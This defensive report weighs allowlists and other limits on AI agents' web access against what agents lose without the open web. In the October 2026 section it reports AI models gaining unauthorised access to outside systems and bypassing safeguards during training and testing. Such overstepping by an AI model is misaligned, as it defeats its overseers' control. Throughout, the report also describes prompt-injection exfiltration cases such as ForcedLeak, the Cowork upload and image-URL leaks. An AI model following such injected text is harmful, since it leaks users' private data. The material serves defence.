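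Data can leak without the agent opening a page. An image in an answer has an address too, and the app may request it as soon as it displays the answer. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how the blogger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. In May of that year, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading most images, and OpenAI added its first safeguard in December. Search tools can leak data in a similar way. In September 2025, Willison described a flaw in the agent of Notion, a note-taking and document app, whose search tool accepted whole web addresses as queries. Hidden text in a PDF could make the agent put a client list into such an address.

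A strict allowlist closes this route for any unlisted domain the attacker owns, whatever the rest of the address contains. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, makes control of outbound network traffic one of three mandatory protections for coding agents. It also recommends restricting DNS, the service that turns a domain name into a network address. A DNS lookup can carry data to an outsider, so a filter that acts only after the lookup may be too late.

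The hospital could instead tell the model to keep patient data confidential, but how well this works depends heavily on the wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested agents that held a secret while reading untrusted text. A policy against revealing the secret "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to 0%. When the policy named particular behaviours without that general clause, the rate was 48.8%.

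Newer agents resist these attacks much better. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with a classifier that reviews their actions. He doubts that such a classifier could catch a malicious software package that the agent installs during ordinary setup. The package's code could then steal the data without any further mistake by the model. Egress control would still help, because it also limits where the package can connect.

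### What a reputable site lets other people receive

Outsiders can also receive what an agent sends through reputable sites other than GitHub. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), from a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, examines several commonly approved domains. Programmers list npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, so their agents can download code, but anyone with a free account can also publish a package there. Companies list `docs.google.com` to reach their own documents, but the domain also hosts Google Forms, which anyone can use to collect what people enter. An entry that covers all of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud storage includes every customer's account, even one an attacker has just opened.

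PromptArmor therefore recommends approving one exact host instead of everything under a cloud provider's domain. It also suggests asking whether users of a service can get their own addresses and monitor the traffic to them, and whether an outsider could make the agent submit data with the outsider's credentials or to a page the outsider controls. A journal site that only serves articles would probably pass these checks, but the same journal's manuscript submission system might not.

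A trusted site can also redirect the agent to a different address, as many legitimate sites do for links in newsletters or advertisements. If the software checks only the first domain, the agent can start at a trusted site and end up at an attacker's, so the software has to check the destination of every redirect.

A domain filter doesn't inspect what the agent sends, so it also can't allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads. An organisation that wants finer rules can install its own proxy to inspect the traffic, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains for Claude Code. That proxy will handle passwords and patient data in readable form. Anthropic also warns of domain fronting, in which a request carries an approved name that the filter checks but goes to a different site on the same hosting network.

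Even the user's inbox can be an unsafe destination. Willison describes a flaw, reported in May 2026, in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent that could email its user without asking for approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening an email could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

### Permitted domains that became exits

Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that use their customer records. On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw called ForcedLeak, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. An attacker could hide instructions in a company's public enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent would also follow the attacker's instructions and send customer data out in the address of an image.

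Salesforce let its pages load images only from listed domains, which should have blocked the request. But one listed domain, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had expired and was on sale for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers registered it and received data in their server logs. The data at risk included customers' contact details, information about planned sales and internal communications, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports.

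Salesforce recovered the domain and corrected its list. From 8 September 2025, it also stopped its agents from producing or contacting addresses outside a list of "Trusted URLs". TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI Against Prompt* notes that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. These changes closed the known leak, but a domain that a customer adds can also expire. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the instructions for a newer product, uses `docs.google.com` as its example entry, and PromptArmor warns about that domain. Whether the entry could cause a leak depends on what the agent can send there.

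Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs commands in an isolated virtual machine that can reach only a few domains. These include `api.anthropic.com`, Anthropic's service for running its models and storing files. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that hidden text in a document could make Claude upload a confidential file from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The domain check allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the demonstration took the largest file available.

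Anthropic could not remove its own domain from the list. According to InfoQ (2026), it added a proxy that accepts only the access token issued for the current session, so an upload with someone else's credentials now fails. InfoQ concludes that listing a domain gives the agent access to every function that domain offers. A hospital that has to allow a file-sharing service would need a similar check that limits the agent to the hospital's own account.

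A vendor's default allowlist can include a site that attackers can use to collect stolen data. In November 2025, PromptArmor found that the default list for the browser in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a site that logs incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there. A hostile web page could make the agent send code and cloud credentials to that site. Google had already listed this kind of data leak as a known issue it was working to fix.

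The proxy that enforces the list can also have faults. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a version of Claude Code's sandbox that allowed all outgoing traffic when it was set to block all of it. Anthropic fixed the fault on 26 November 2025. An administrator can catch a fault like this by asking the agent to open a harmless site that isn't on the list.

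### OpenAI's exact-address check

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI described a rule for ChatGPT that doesn't depend on a site's reputation. It works in four steps:

1. An independent crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When the agent is about to load a page or an image, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
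3. If the address is there, the agent loads it automatically.
4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

Suppose the crawler has recorded `https://clinic.example/trials`. The agent can open that page, but it can't automatically open `https://clinic.example/trials?patient=jane-doe`. The crawler has no access to the conversation that mentions Jane Doe, so it is very unlikely to have recorded an address containing her name.

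OpenAI gives two arguments against relying on a list of trusted sites. First, a redirect can take the agent from a trusted site to a hostile one. Second, people use far more of the web than the best-known sites, so a rigid list produces frequent warnings and false alarms, which users learn to click through.

A redirect from an allowed site to a hostile one can get past a filter that checks only the first domain. If the filter checks every connection, it will block the hostile site whichever link led there.

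The argument about warnings is stronger. Willison reports a controlled study for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary permission prompts of a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. But any design that lets the user override it has this problem, and OpenAI's own check can also end in a warning. An allowlist can block unlisted domains without a prompt, as Claude Code does under a setting for organisations. Users then have no warning to dismiss, although some will not be able to finish their work.

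OpenAI says its check guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak user-specific data through the address. The company doesn't vouch for the page's content or promise that browsing is otherwise safe. The guarantee also doesn't cover data sent in other parts of a request. In the Cowork case, the stolen file was in the body of the upload, not its address.

Small leaks through addresses also remain possible. If an attacker owns two public pages, the agent's choice between them can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about the user. A choice among 1,000 pages reveals about ten bits, or roughly two letters of a name. To make longer messages harder to send, Embrace The Red suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing repeat visits to the same address within a session. The post also warns that a safeguard works only where developers remember to use it. OpenAI's earlier safeguard,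 for example, was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps.

*The Framing Gap* offers some evidence that ChatGPT's protections help. None of its 48 valid trials in ChatGPT leaked the secret, while the model that developers access directly leaked it in up to 100% of trials. The study could not determine which protection was responsible. If the trials were independent, the results would still be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6% in ChatGPT.

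In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a stricter Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Even in this mode, an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's head of security said the mode is for people at higher risk and that they lose some functionality by using it. Willison approves of the design, but points out that offering it implies ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

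### Three rules on the same four requests

The table compares a domain list, OpenAI's check, and the rule in Anthropic's fetch tool, which opens only addresses already in the conversation. The domain filter is assumed to check redirects too.

| Request | Domain list | Exact-address check | Only addresses from the user or earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public article on a listed journal's site, whose address the model remembers from training | Allowed | Allowed if the crawler has recorded it | Refused until the address appears in the conversation |
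| An address on an attacker's site, with a patient's name added by the model | Refused | Not loaded automatically | Refused |
| An address on a listed site where outsiders can collect data, with a patient's name added by the model | Allowed, and the name leaks | Not loaded automatically | Refused |
| An attacker's public page with hidden instructions, found through search | Refused | Allowed if the crawler has recorded it | Allowed |

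The domain list fails on the third request because it doesn't check anything after the domain. The other two rules fail on the fourth request because they don't check who wrote the page.

Anthropic's rule also depends on where the addresses in a conversation come from. Willison (2025) warns in *Claude API* that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, so an attacker's link can count as one the user supplied. The loophole of July 2026 came from links inside fetched pages, and a researcher used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic closed it by stopping the tool from following those links. An agent that reads a guideline may therefore have to search for a trial the guideline cites instead of opening the link.

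A hospital can require each request to pass both a domain list and the exact-address check. The agent could then open the journal article if the crawler had recorded its address, but could not automatically make any of the other three requests. It would also lose ordinary searches on listed sites whenever the model had to compose an address the crawler had never seen. To allow these searches, the hospital could provide a connector to the database or keep patient records away from the agent that does the searching. The domain list would still block a sound article from a publisher nobody had thought to add.

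## What an agent loses when its sources are restricted

If the hospital's list blocks a sound article, the hospital loses nothing if the agent finds the same facts on a permitted site. If the agent can't find them, it has no answer or only an old one. This is most likely for rare subjects and small languages, because few sites cover them. Some sites are useful only if the agent can interact with them live. Staff also have to spend time deciding which exceptions to allow.

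### Vetted articles against the open web

The most direct measurement of missing answers comes from Iceland, which planned a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Before the vote, Einarsson and colleagues tested two ways for Evrópuvefur, a public information service at the University of Iceland, to answer questions about the EU. In one, Google's Gemini model received the articles that best matched each question from an archive of about 670 expert-written, editor-approved articles. In the other, Gemini searched the open web, with instructions to prefer reputable sites and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan outlets.

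The service had not reopened, so there were no questions from real users to test. Instead, a model wrote 287 questions from material on the public debate, covering policy arguments, history, common misconceptions and comparisons with countries such as Norway. The system answered each question both ways. Five social science students with a background in European affairs made 551 evaluations of 449 of the answers. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it answered the question and whether it was factually accurate, and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

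The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, and the archive answers did so in 48.5%. Reviewers saw both versions for 179 questions. Only the web version answered the question in 82 of these cases, and only the archive version did in 8.

The Icelandic archive covered about half the questions, and better sources can't easily make up for a gap that wide. In the earlier calculation based on the neurology test, a list had to cover 77 to 91% of questions before a model was as accurate with it as on the open web.

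When the archive lacked the material, Gemini's answers usually included a warning. Of all its archive answers, 70% included a statement that the archive did not hold enough information. Reviewers judged that many of these answers still addressed the question, so the 70% is not a refusal rate. In roughly 45% of the archive evaluations, the answer failed to address the question but included the warning, and in about another 7% it failed without the warning.

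Einarsson and colleagues regard an honest "I can't answer that from my sources" as close to what a public service should want. A clinician who reads it knows to look elsewhere. Failures that come without a warning are more concerning, but the web answers had slightly more of these than the restricted ones. Of the web answers, 8.5% failed to address the question, almost always without a warning.

### What the extra answers were worth

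The table gives the share of evaluations in which an answer passed each criterion. The last two columns leave out answers that did not address the question.

| Criterion | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, question answered | Web, question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
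| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The web looks more accurate in the first pair of columns because an answer with no information tends to fail several criteria at once. Among answers that addressed the question, the web and archive answers were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, and reviewers considered more of the archive answers fit to publish. This comparison somewhat favors the archive, since its answers covered a different and probably easier set of questions.

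By these figures, for every 100 evaluations, the web produced about 66 usable answers, which addressed the question and were publishable, and 26 poor ones, which addressed it but were not publishable. The archive produced 42 usable answers and 6 poor ones. Restricting Gemini to the archive therefore lost 24 usable answers and avoided 20 poor ones. On those numbers, the restriction is worthwhile if a poor answer does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a usable one does good. A hospital might accept the restriction for questions about drug doses but reject it for questions about visiting hours. The count is approximate, partly because reviewers agreed with one another least about which answers were publishable.

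Sources were a large part of what reviewers disliked about the web answers. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%). Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. Each answer cited almost six sources on average, so reviewers flagged only about a tenth of the citations. In their comments, they most often objected to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and secondary reports cited when a primary source was available. They flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster with a declared anti-EU stance and more than half of those to a tabloid-style site.

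The matching figure for the archive was 6%, but the two can't be compared directly because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date. The 35% is also uncertain, because most answers had a single reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source for only six answers.

A member of the public would have had trouble telling which web answers relied on poor sources. Answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they read or how often they contained invented material. Reviewers judged 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable, against 81% of the others, so a careful editor would have caught some of the problem, but someone asking a chatbot a question has no editor to check the answer.

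### A list of preferred sites in the prompt

Asking an agent to prefer trusted domains, instead of restricting it to them, might avoid the missing answers, but in a test by Einarsson and colleagues most citations still went to other sites. They ran the 287 questions through web search twice more, once with a list of trusted domains in the prompt and once without it. The list raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% (about 160 of 1,330) to 21% (about 250 of 1,183).

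This test measured only how far the model followed the list, not the quality of the sources, and an unlisted site may still be a good one. But if an organisation relies on a preference this weak, its agent will probably keep citing sites that nobody has vetted.

The open web did not guarantee the best sources either. RÚV, the Icelandic public broadcaster, is the country's most widely used news source, yet the service's 287 web answers never cited it. In the prompt test, it received 50 citations with the list and 50 without. The news outlets the service cited had audiences to the right of the population, while the audiences of those cited in the prompt test matched the population almost exactly. The model and questions were the same and the prompts were nearly identical, but the test asked for citations in a structured format and ran a few days apart from the main run. Those were the main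 differences. A hospital that checks its agent's sources once therefore can't assume they will stay the same after it changes a setting.

### Old material and missing material

The articles in the Icelandic archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so the test measured the combined effect of having old sources and having few of them. The agent would surely have answered more questions with an archive of the same size containing articles from 2026, but the results can't show how many more.

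The results by subject suggest that the archive's age was only part of the problem. The archive left 59% of questions about positions in the current debate unanswered, as expected of articles written 13 years earlier, but it also left 55% of questions about historical context unanswered. Some of the history questions may have concerned events after 2013, but if age were the only cause, the difference between the two figures should have been much larger. Some questions probably went unanswered because the archive had only 670 articles.

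The archive's age seems to have caused more missing answers than wrong ones. Reviewers flagged an outdated source in 16 of the 262 archive answers they examined. Many of the questions were about 2026, and the model could often tell that nothing in the archive dealt with them. It has no such clue that a page is outdated when the page answers the question directly, for instance with a drug dose that has since changed.

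This can happen with collections far larger than the Icelandic one. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes search that uses only the company's own cached index. It is available to some healthcare, education and government customers, among others, and some regulated organisations have it by default. OpenAI updates some pages quickly but doesn't promise to refresh any particular page by a set time. The results may not show when OpenAI copied a page, and the user may see no sign that the search is offline.

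If a regulator adds a warning to a drug's label on Monday, an agent that relies on a copy stored the previous Friday will leave the warning out. The clinician may be unable to tell from the answer that the copy is three days old. OpenAI recommends live search for the latest information where an organisation permits it. It also tells customers not to use offline search as proof of what a page said at a given time, which would matter if the hospital later had to explain a treatment decision.

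### Pages that never enter the collection

Offline search also misses pages altogether. OpenAI lists several reasons:

- The site blocks crawlers, often with a file called robots.txt that tells them what they may copy.
- The page requires a login or changes for each visitor.
- The page depends on scripts, small programs that load its content in the browser.
- The page is new or rarely visited, or the site's structure makes it hard to find.

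If a user asks for a page that isn't in the collection, ChatGPT may either report that it cannot open the page or prompt the user to upload it.

A publisher that blocks crawlers limits what an agent can read, and its reasons may have nothing to do with quality. A subscription journal has a good reason to keep crawlers out, while a propaganda network that writes for AI systems, as the Pravda network apparently does, wants them to copy everything. A collection limited to pages that crawlers are allowed to copy could therefore lose careful publishers faster than careless ones. A live allowlist could have the same problem, because the hospital can permit its agent to contact a journal, but the journal can still block the agent. Before relying on either design, the hospital should try to retrieve a few articles from each source it considers essential.

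Pages that require a login or scripts often let people carry out a task. A stored copy of a dose calculator may show the empty form but can't perform the calculation. A stored booking page shows the appointments that were free when the crawler visited. The agent also can't log in to a supplier's site to check whether a drug is in stock. For such pages, OpenAI suggests uploaded files, exported data or approved connectors. These can replace a price list or a set of records quite well, but a file can't replace a site where the agent has to place an order.

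### Rare subjects and small languages

Offline search may have thin coverage of specialised sites, and OpenAI says that coverage and freshness also vary by language and region. An allowlist of famous domains has the same weakness, but more severe. The sites that AI search tools cite without restrictions indicate how much such a list would leave out. Zhang and colleagues looked up the cited domains in Tranco's popularity ranking, where rank 1 is the most visited domain.

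| Search tool | Median rank of cited domains | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 40,442 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 48,208 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 43,119 |
| Grok | 2,507 | 42,847 |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 64,121 |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 69,054 |
| Google (ordinary search) | 746 | 41,428 |
| Bing (ordinary search) | 2,412 | 48,125 |

An allowlist of the 1,000 most popular domains would exclude more than half of the domains cited by each AI tool in the table except ChatGPT. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of the cited domains are very obscure. Ordinary search engines also send people to little-known sites, so this isn't unique to AI tools.

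The AI tools cited an average of 3.4 domains per answer. Suppose an answer draws on three domains, each with an independent 50% chance of being on the allowlist. One answer in eight would keep all its sources, one in eight would lose all of them, and the rest would lose one or two. The agent could still answer most questions, but usually with fewer sources to check against one another. How much the user loses depends on whether the missing pages contained information that the remaining ones lack.

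An agent restricted to a short list of sources may lose little on popular subjects. Wikipedia alone accounted for 32% of the citations to domains with a Media Bias/Fact Check rating, so a short list that includes such heavily cited sites can keep a large share of the citations. It can still lose the sources that unusual questions depend on. Influenza has hundreds of good sources, but the best page on a rare inherited disease may be on the site of a patients' association or a single university clinic. Few people visit these sites, so a list based on traffic would omit them.

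Sites in small languages are at a similar disadvantage. Even a site that everyone in Iceland reads has only a few hundred thousand regular visitors, so it will rank below many mediocre American sites. The hospital could avoid this by choosing sites in each language separately, but it would need staff who can judge those sites.

The ranks describe what the tools cited in the summer of 2025, and a citation doesn't prove that the page was useful. The queries came largely from topics trending in the United States, and entertainment and sport made up 44% of them. Medical questions may depend on fewer institutions, as in the test by Masanneck and colleagues with two neurology domains. To get a better estimate, a hospital could let its agent search the open web for a few weeks without access to patient records, then count how many of the sources its clinicians found useful are missing from the draft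 allowlist.

### Two AI companies cut off their own models

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar losses in their own research. On 9 October, Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations of its models. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the restrictions will stay until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models with no internet access. Both decisions followed incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during training or testing.

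The companies wanted to protect other people's systems from their agents, whereas the hospital wants to protect its agent from what other people publish. The companies' decisions are evidence of what an organisation gives up when its agents lose the live web, and of how much work it takes to replace it. Because the companies had a different aim, their decisions are not evidence that restricted sources make answers more accurate.

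OpenAI replaced the live web with a large collection of indexed and stored pages. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), it calls this an "offline world" in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". It plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access.

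The word "most" implies that some tests still need the live web. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others, so it lost some measurements. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) had reported in August that internet access could make tests more realistic. A stored page doesn't change or go offline during a task unless someone builds those events into the simulation. An agent that does well in offline tests may therefore still have trouble with a real booking site.

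OpenAI had begun isolating its research from the internet that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company first paused research-cluster runs in which a model could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, many workloads using its most capable model, Astra, were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

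After the move, OpenAI paused training again in late September to strengthen the isolation, and it has reserved what it calls "substantial compute" for constantly testing its defences. Monitoring its models also uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, although OpenAI would need some monitoring even with an open connection.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect require research teams to move into them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI took the less drastic step of isolating the environments in which its models work. But few organisations could copy and index enough of the web to do the same, so a hospital,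 for example, would have to buy access to such a collection.

### The work of approving exceptions

InfoCom also cites an OpenAI security engineer on why isolation is hard to maintain. Training uses many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments that need them. Any of those changes can require access that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

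A hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose each of its 500 clinicians needs one unlisted site a month, which comes to about 25 requests per working day. If it takes 20 minutes to check who publishes a site, who else can post there and who could receive data through it, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day. At two minutes each they would take less than an hour, but the reviewer would probably approve almost everything, much as users click through security warnings.

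A strict allowlist can lead to riskier behaviour than a slightly longer one, because even a careful approval of a new source may come too late to be useful. A clinician who needs an answer while the patient is in the room may find the page on a phone and paste its text into the chat. OpenAI recommends uploading or pasting material that offline search can't reach, and this is often sensible. However, pasted text arrives as part of the user's message, so a hidden instruction in it may have more authority than if the agent had fetched the page itself.

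Requests also reveal only some of the gaps, because people can't ask for a page they don't know exists. The warnings in the Icelandic answers are more helpful, since the service could record them to see which subjects its archive lacks. Einarsson and colleagues recommend widening and updating the archive in response, rather than letting the model answer more freely from memory. In their test, the archive failed most often on the current political debate, so the first articles to commission would have been on that subject.

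## Designs between the open web and a fixed list

Approving sites one by one is slow because a person has to decide before the agent can read anything. Some newer designs avoid this by having software draw up a short list for each task. Others let the agent read almost anything and restrict what it can do afterwards.

### A new list for each task

An agent ordering gloves for the hospital needs the suppliers' sites, not the buyer's bank or webmail. But if the buyer is logged in to those in the same browser, an agent that obeys an injected instruction could open them too. A fixed list won't prevent this if the bank and webmail are on it.

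*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's plan to limit the agent in its Chrome browser to sites relevant to the current task. The limits apply to origins, which are roughly the first part of a web address, such as `https://gloves.example`. Browsers already use origins to keep one site from reading another's data. The design keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent can see content from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable origins. It can pass what it has read to read-writable origins only.

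Suppose the buyer asks the agent to compare two suppliers and fill a basket at the cheaper one. The agent's planning model proposes both sites, and a gating function checks whether they fit the task. If the agent later tries to open a third site, a separate model checks its relevance before Chrome adds the site and loads the page. Chrome makes the same check when a page redirects the browser to a new origin. None of these checks uses web page content, so an injected instruction can't reach the checking models directly. Any address the planning model composes must also pass a public-address check like OpenAI's.

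The buyer keeps access to any site the task needs and doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve the site. Chrome's agent still asks for confirmation before it opens a banking or medical site on a list of sensitive sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase, or sends a message.

Origin sets can also hide part of a page. An advertisement usually comes from a different origin than the article around it, so the design keeps it from the model, but a hostile comment stored on the article's own origin remains visible. Google's first version, in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable set and did not yet include the limits on reading. Parker gives no figures for how many tasks the agent completes or how many attacks the design stops.

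The gating function tests for relevance, not reliability. An attacker's article on dosing an uncommon drug is highly relevant to a question about that drug, so the check would probably admit it. The article could mislead the agent, but it couldn't make the agent act on any site outside the read-writable set. That set could be empty for a task that only involves reading.

### Taking away one of three powers

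An agent can also read freely if it has nothing to steal or no way to act. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise it or the developer has to find another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

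Meta's main example is an assistant that manages a user's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, by giving it no real inbox, or by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Two of these remedies are allowlists, one restricting sources and the other destinations. The hospital can therefore use the rule to decide which kind of list an agent needs, if any.

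| Power removed | What a hospital agent could still do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted input | Update records and send letters, using internal documents and vetted references | Looking things up on the open web |
| Access to private data | Research a disease or compare suppliers on any site | Fitting its answer to a patient's chart |
| Acting or communicating outside | Read a chart alongside stored web pages and draft an answer | Booking, ordering or opening live pages without supervision |

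The design in the second row gives the agent the most access to the web. In Meta's version, a research assistant runs its browser in a sandbox with none of the user's logged-in sessions. The user's question can still contain secrets, as in the earlier merger memo case, so Meta recommends telling users how the agent might share their data.

An agent can sometimes move from one row to another during a task. In Meta's example, it searches the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The hospital's agent could collect studies about a rare disease, lose its network connection, and only then open the patient's chart. An injection from the first stage would still be in the context and could distort the answer, but the agent couldn't send the chart anywhere. If the agent opened the chart before searching, it could leak the chart in its first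 search.

Starting a fresh session also removes the untrusted text, unless the agent carries its notes over. A summary of a hostile page can include the page's instructions, so the developer should treat the summary as untrusted too.

Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it. Some useful agents also don't fit the rule well, such as one that works in the background with nobody there to approve its actions.

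### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is similar to the design in the last row of the table. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

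OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what else the user gives up. ChatGPT can't download files, act on websites as an agent, or retrieve images from the web. The mode also disables deep research, including the setting that lets users choose between preferring certain sites and searching only those. Users can still upload files, generate images and share conversations. OpenAI doesn't publish how many tasks the mode makes impossible, but a clinician who mainly asks short questions would lose far less than one who relies on long research reports.

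Connected apps are harder to restrict, because a hospital may want ChatGPT to read patient records even in Lockdown Mode. For personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes to them, when either conflicts with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk and advises against letting ChatGPT write anywhere an attacker might see, even in a trusted app. An administrator might therefore let ChatGPT add a note to a patient's record but not post in a folder shared with outside contractors.

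The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI also warns that data could still leak through the apps that remain available or through a technique nobody has discovered yet.

### Labels that travel with the data

Removing a capability entirely also blocks its harmless uses. If an agent can't send anything, it can't email a summary to the colleague the user named. Information-flow control is more selective. Software labels each piece of data with its origin, then checks the labels before the agent takes a sensitive action.

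Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a model combines data, the result takes the most restrictive labels among its sources, so a summary of a trusted report and an untrusted web page is untrusted. The system allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data was in the context when the agent chose it. It lets the agent send data out if the same condition holds or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

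A simple version of this design would stop most web agents almost immediately, because once the model has read one web page, the software treats its entire context as untrusted and blocks every consequential action that follows.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. That model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything. Tool results go into variables that the planning model can't read, and an isolated second model extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. The software records the source of each value and checks that record before a sensitive step. An injected sentence might supply a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the program.

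The plan therefore can't depend on what the agent finds. This is a serious limitation for research, where one page often determines what to look for next.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa et al., 2025) reports CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading text that may contain injections. With GPT-4o, no attack on CaMeL succeeded. CaMeL completed 54% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 83% for an unprotected agent. During attacks, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected agent (54.5% compared with 50.0%) because the injections kept the unprotected agent from finishing some tasks.

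Bhagwatkar and colleagues also stopped every AgentDojo attack with a much simpler defence, a model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result. With this defence, the agent completed 74% of tasks. But they warn that the benchmark's attacks are weak, so a perfect score doesn't show that such a filter would stop stronger attacks. CaMeL's protection, by contrast, doesn't depend on recognising an attack's wording.

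Kolluri and colleagues object to comparisons like the one between 54% and 83%, because an unprotected agent reaches the higher figure only if someone approves each risky action or nobody checks them. They propose counting the approvals as well. On AgentDojo, basic labels reduced the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, reduced approvals by up to a factor of 1.9 compared with FIDES, an earlier agent that also used labels.

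Part of this gain comes from asking the user about data instead of actions. If a colleague's email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Fewer prompts should help, since most developers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous request through. However, a user who approves a hostile email without reading it has allowed every instruction in it.

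### One request traced through ROPE

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan as it works but restricts where sensitive values may come from. A sensitive value is one that an attacker could use to do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. In one test task, the user asks the agent to download a document that Lily has shared by email, summarise it and send her the summary.

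Now suppose that someone has hidden a line in the document telling the agent to send the summary to `audit@attacker.example`. ROPE would handle the task like this:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a separate model called the router sees only the user's request and trusted account details, such as the user's contacts. It names Lily as a source for this task. An email recipient must now appear in the request or in content from a named source.
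2. The agent opens the inbox. The email system has verified who sent each message, so the software labels Lily's message as coming from a named source.
3. The agent asks to download the document. The link is in Lily's message, so the software allows it.
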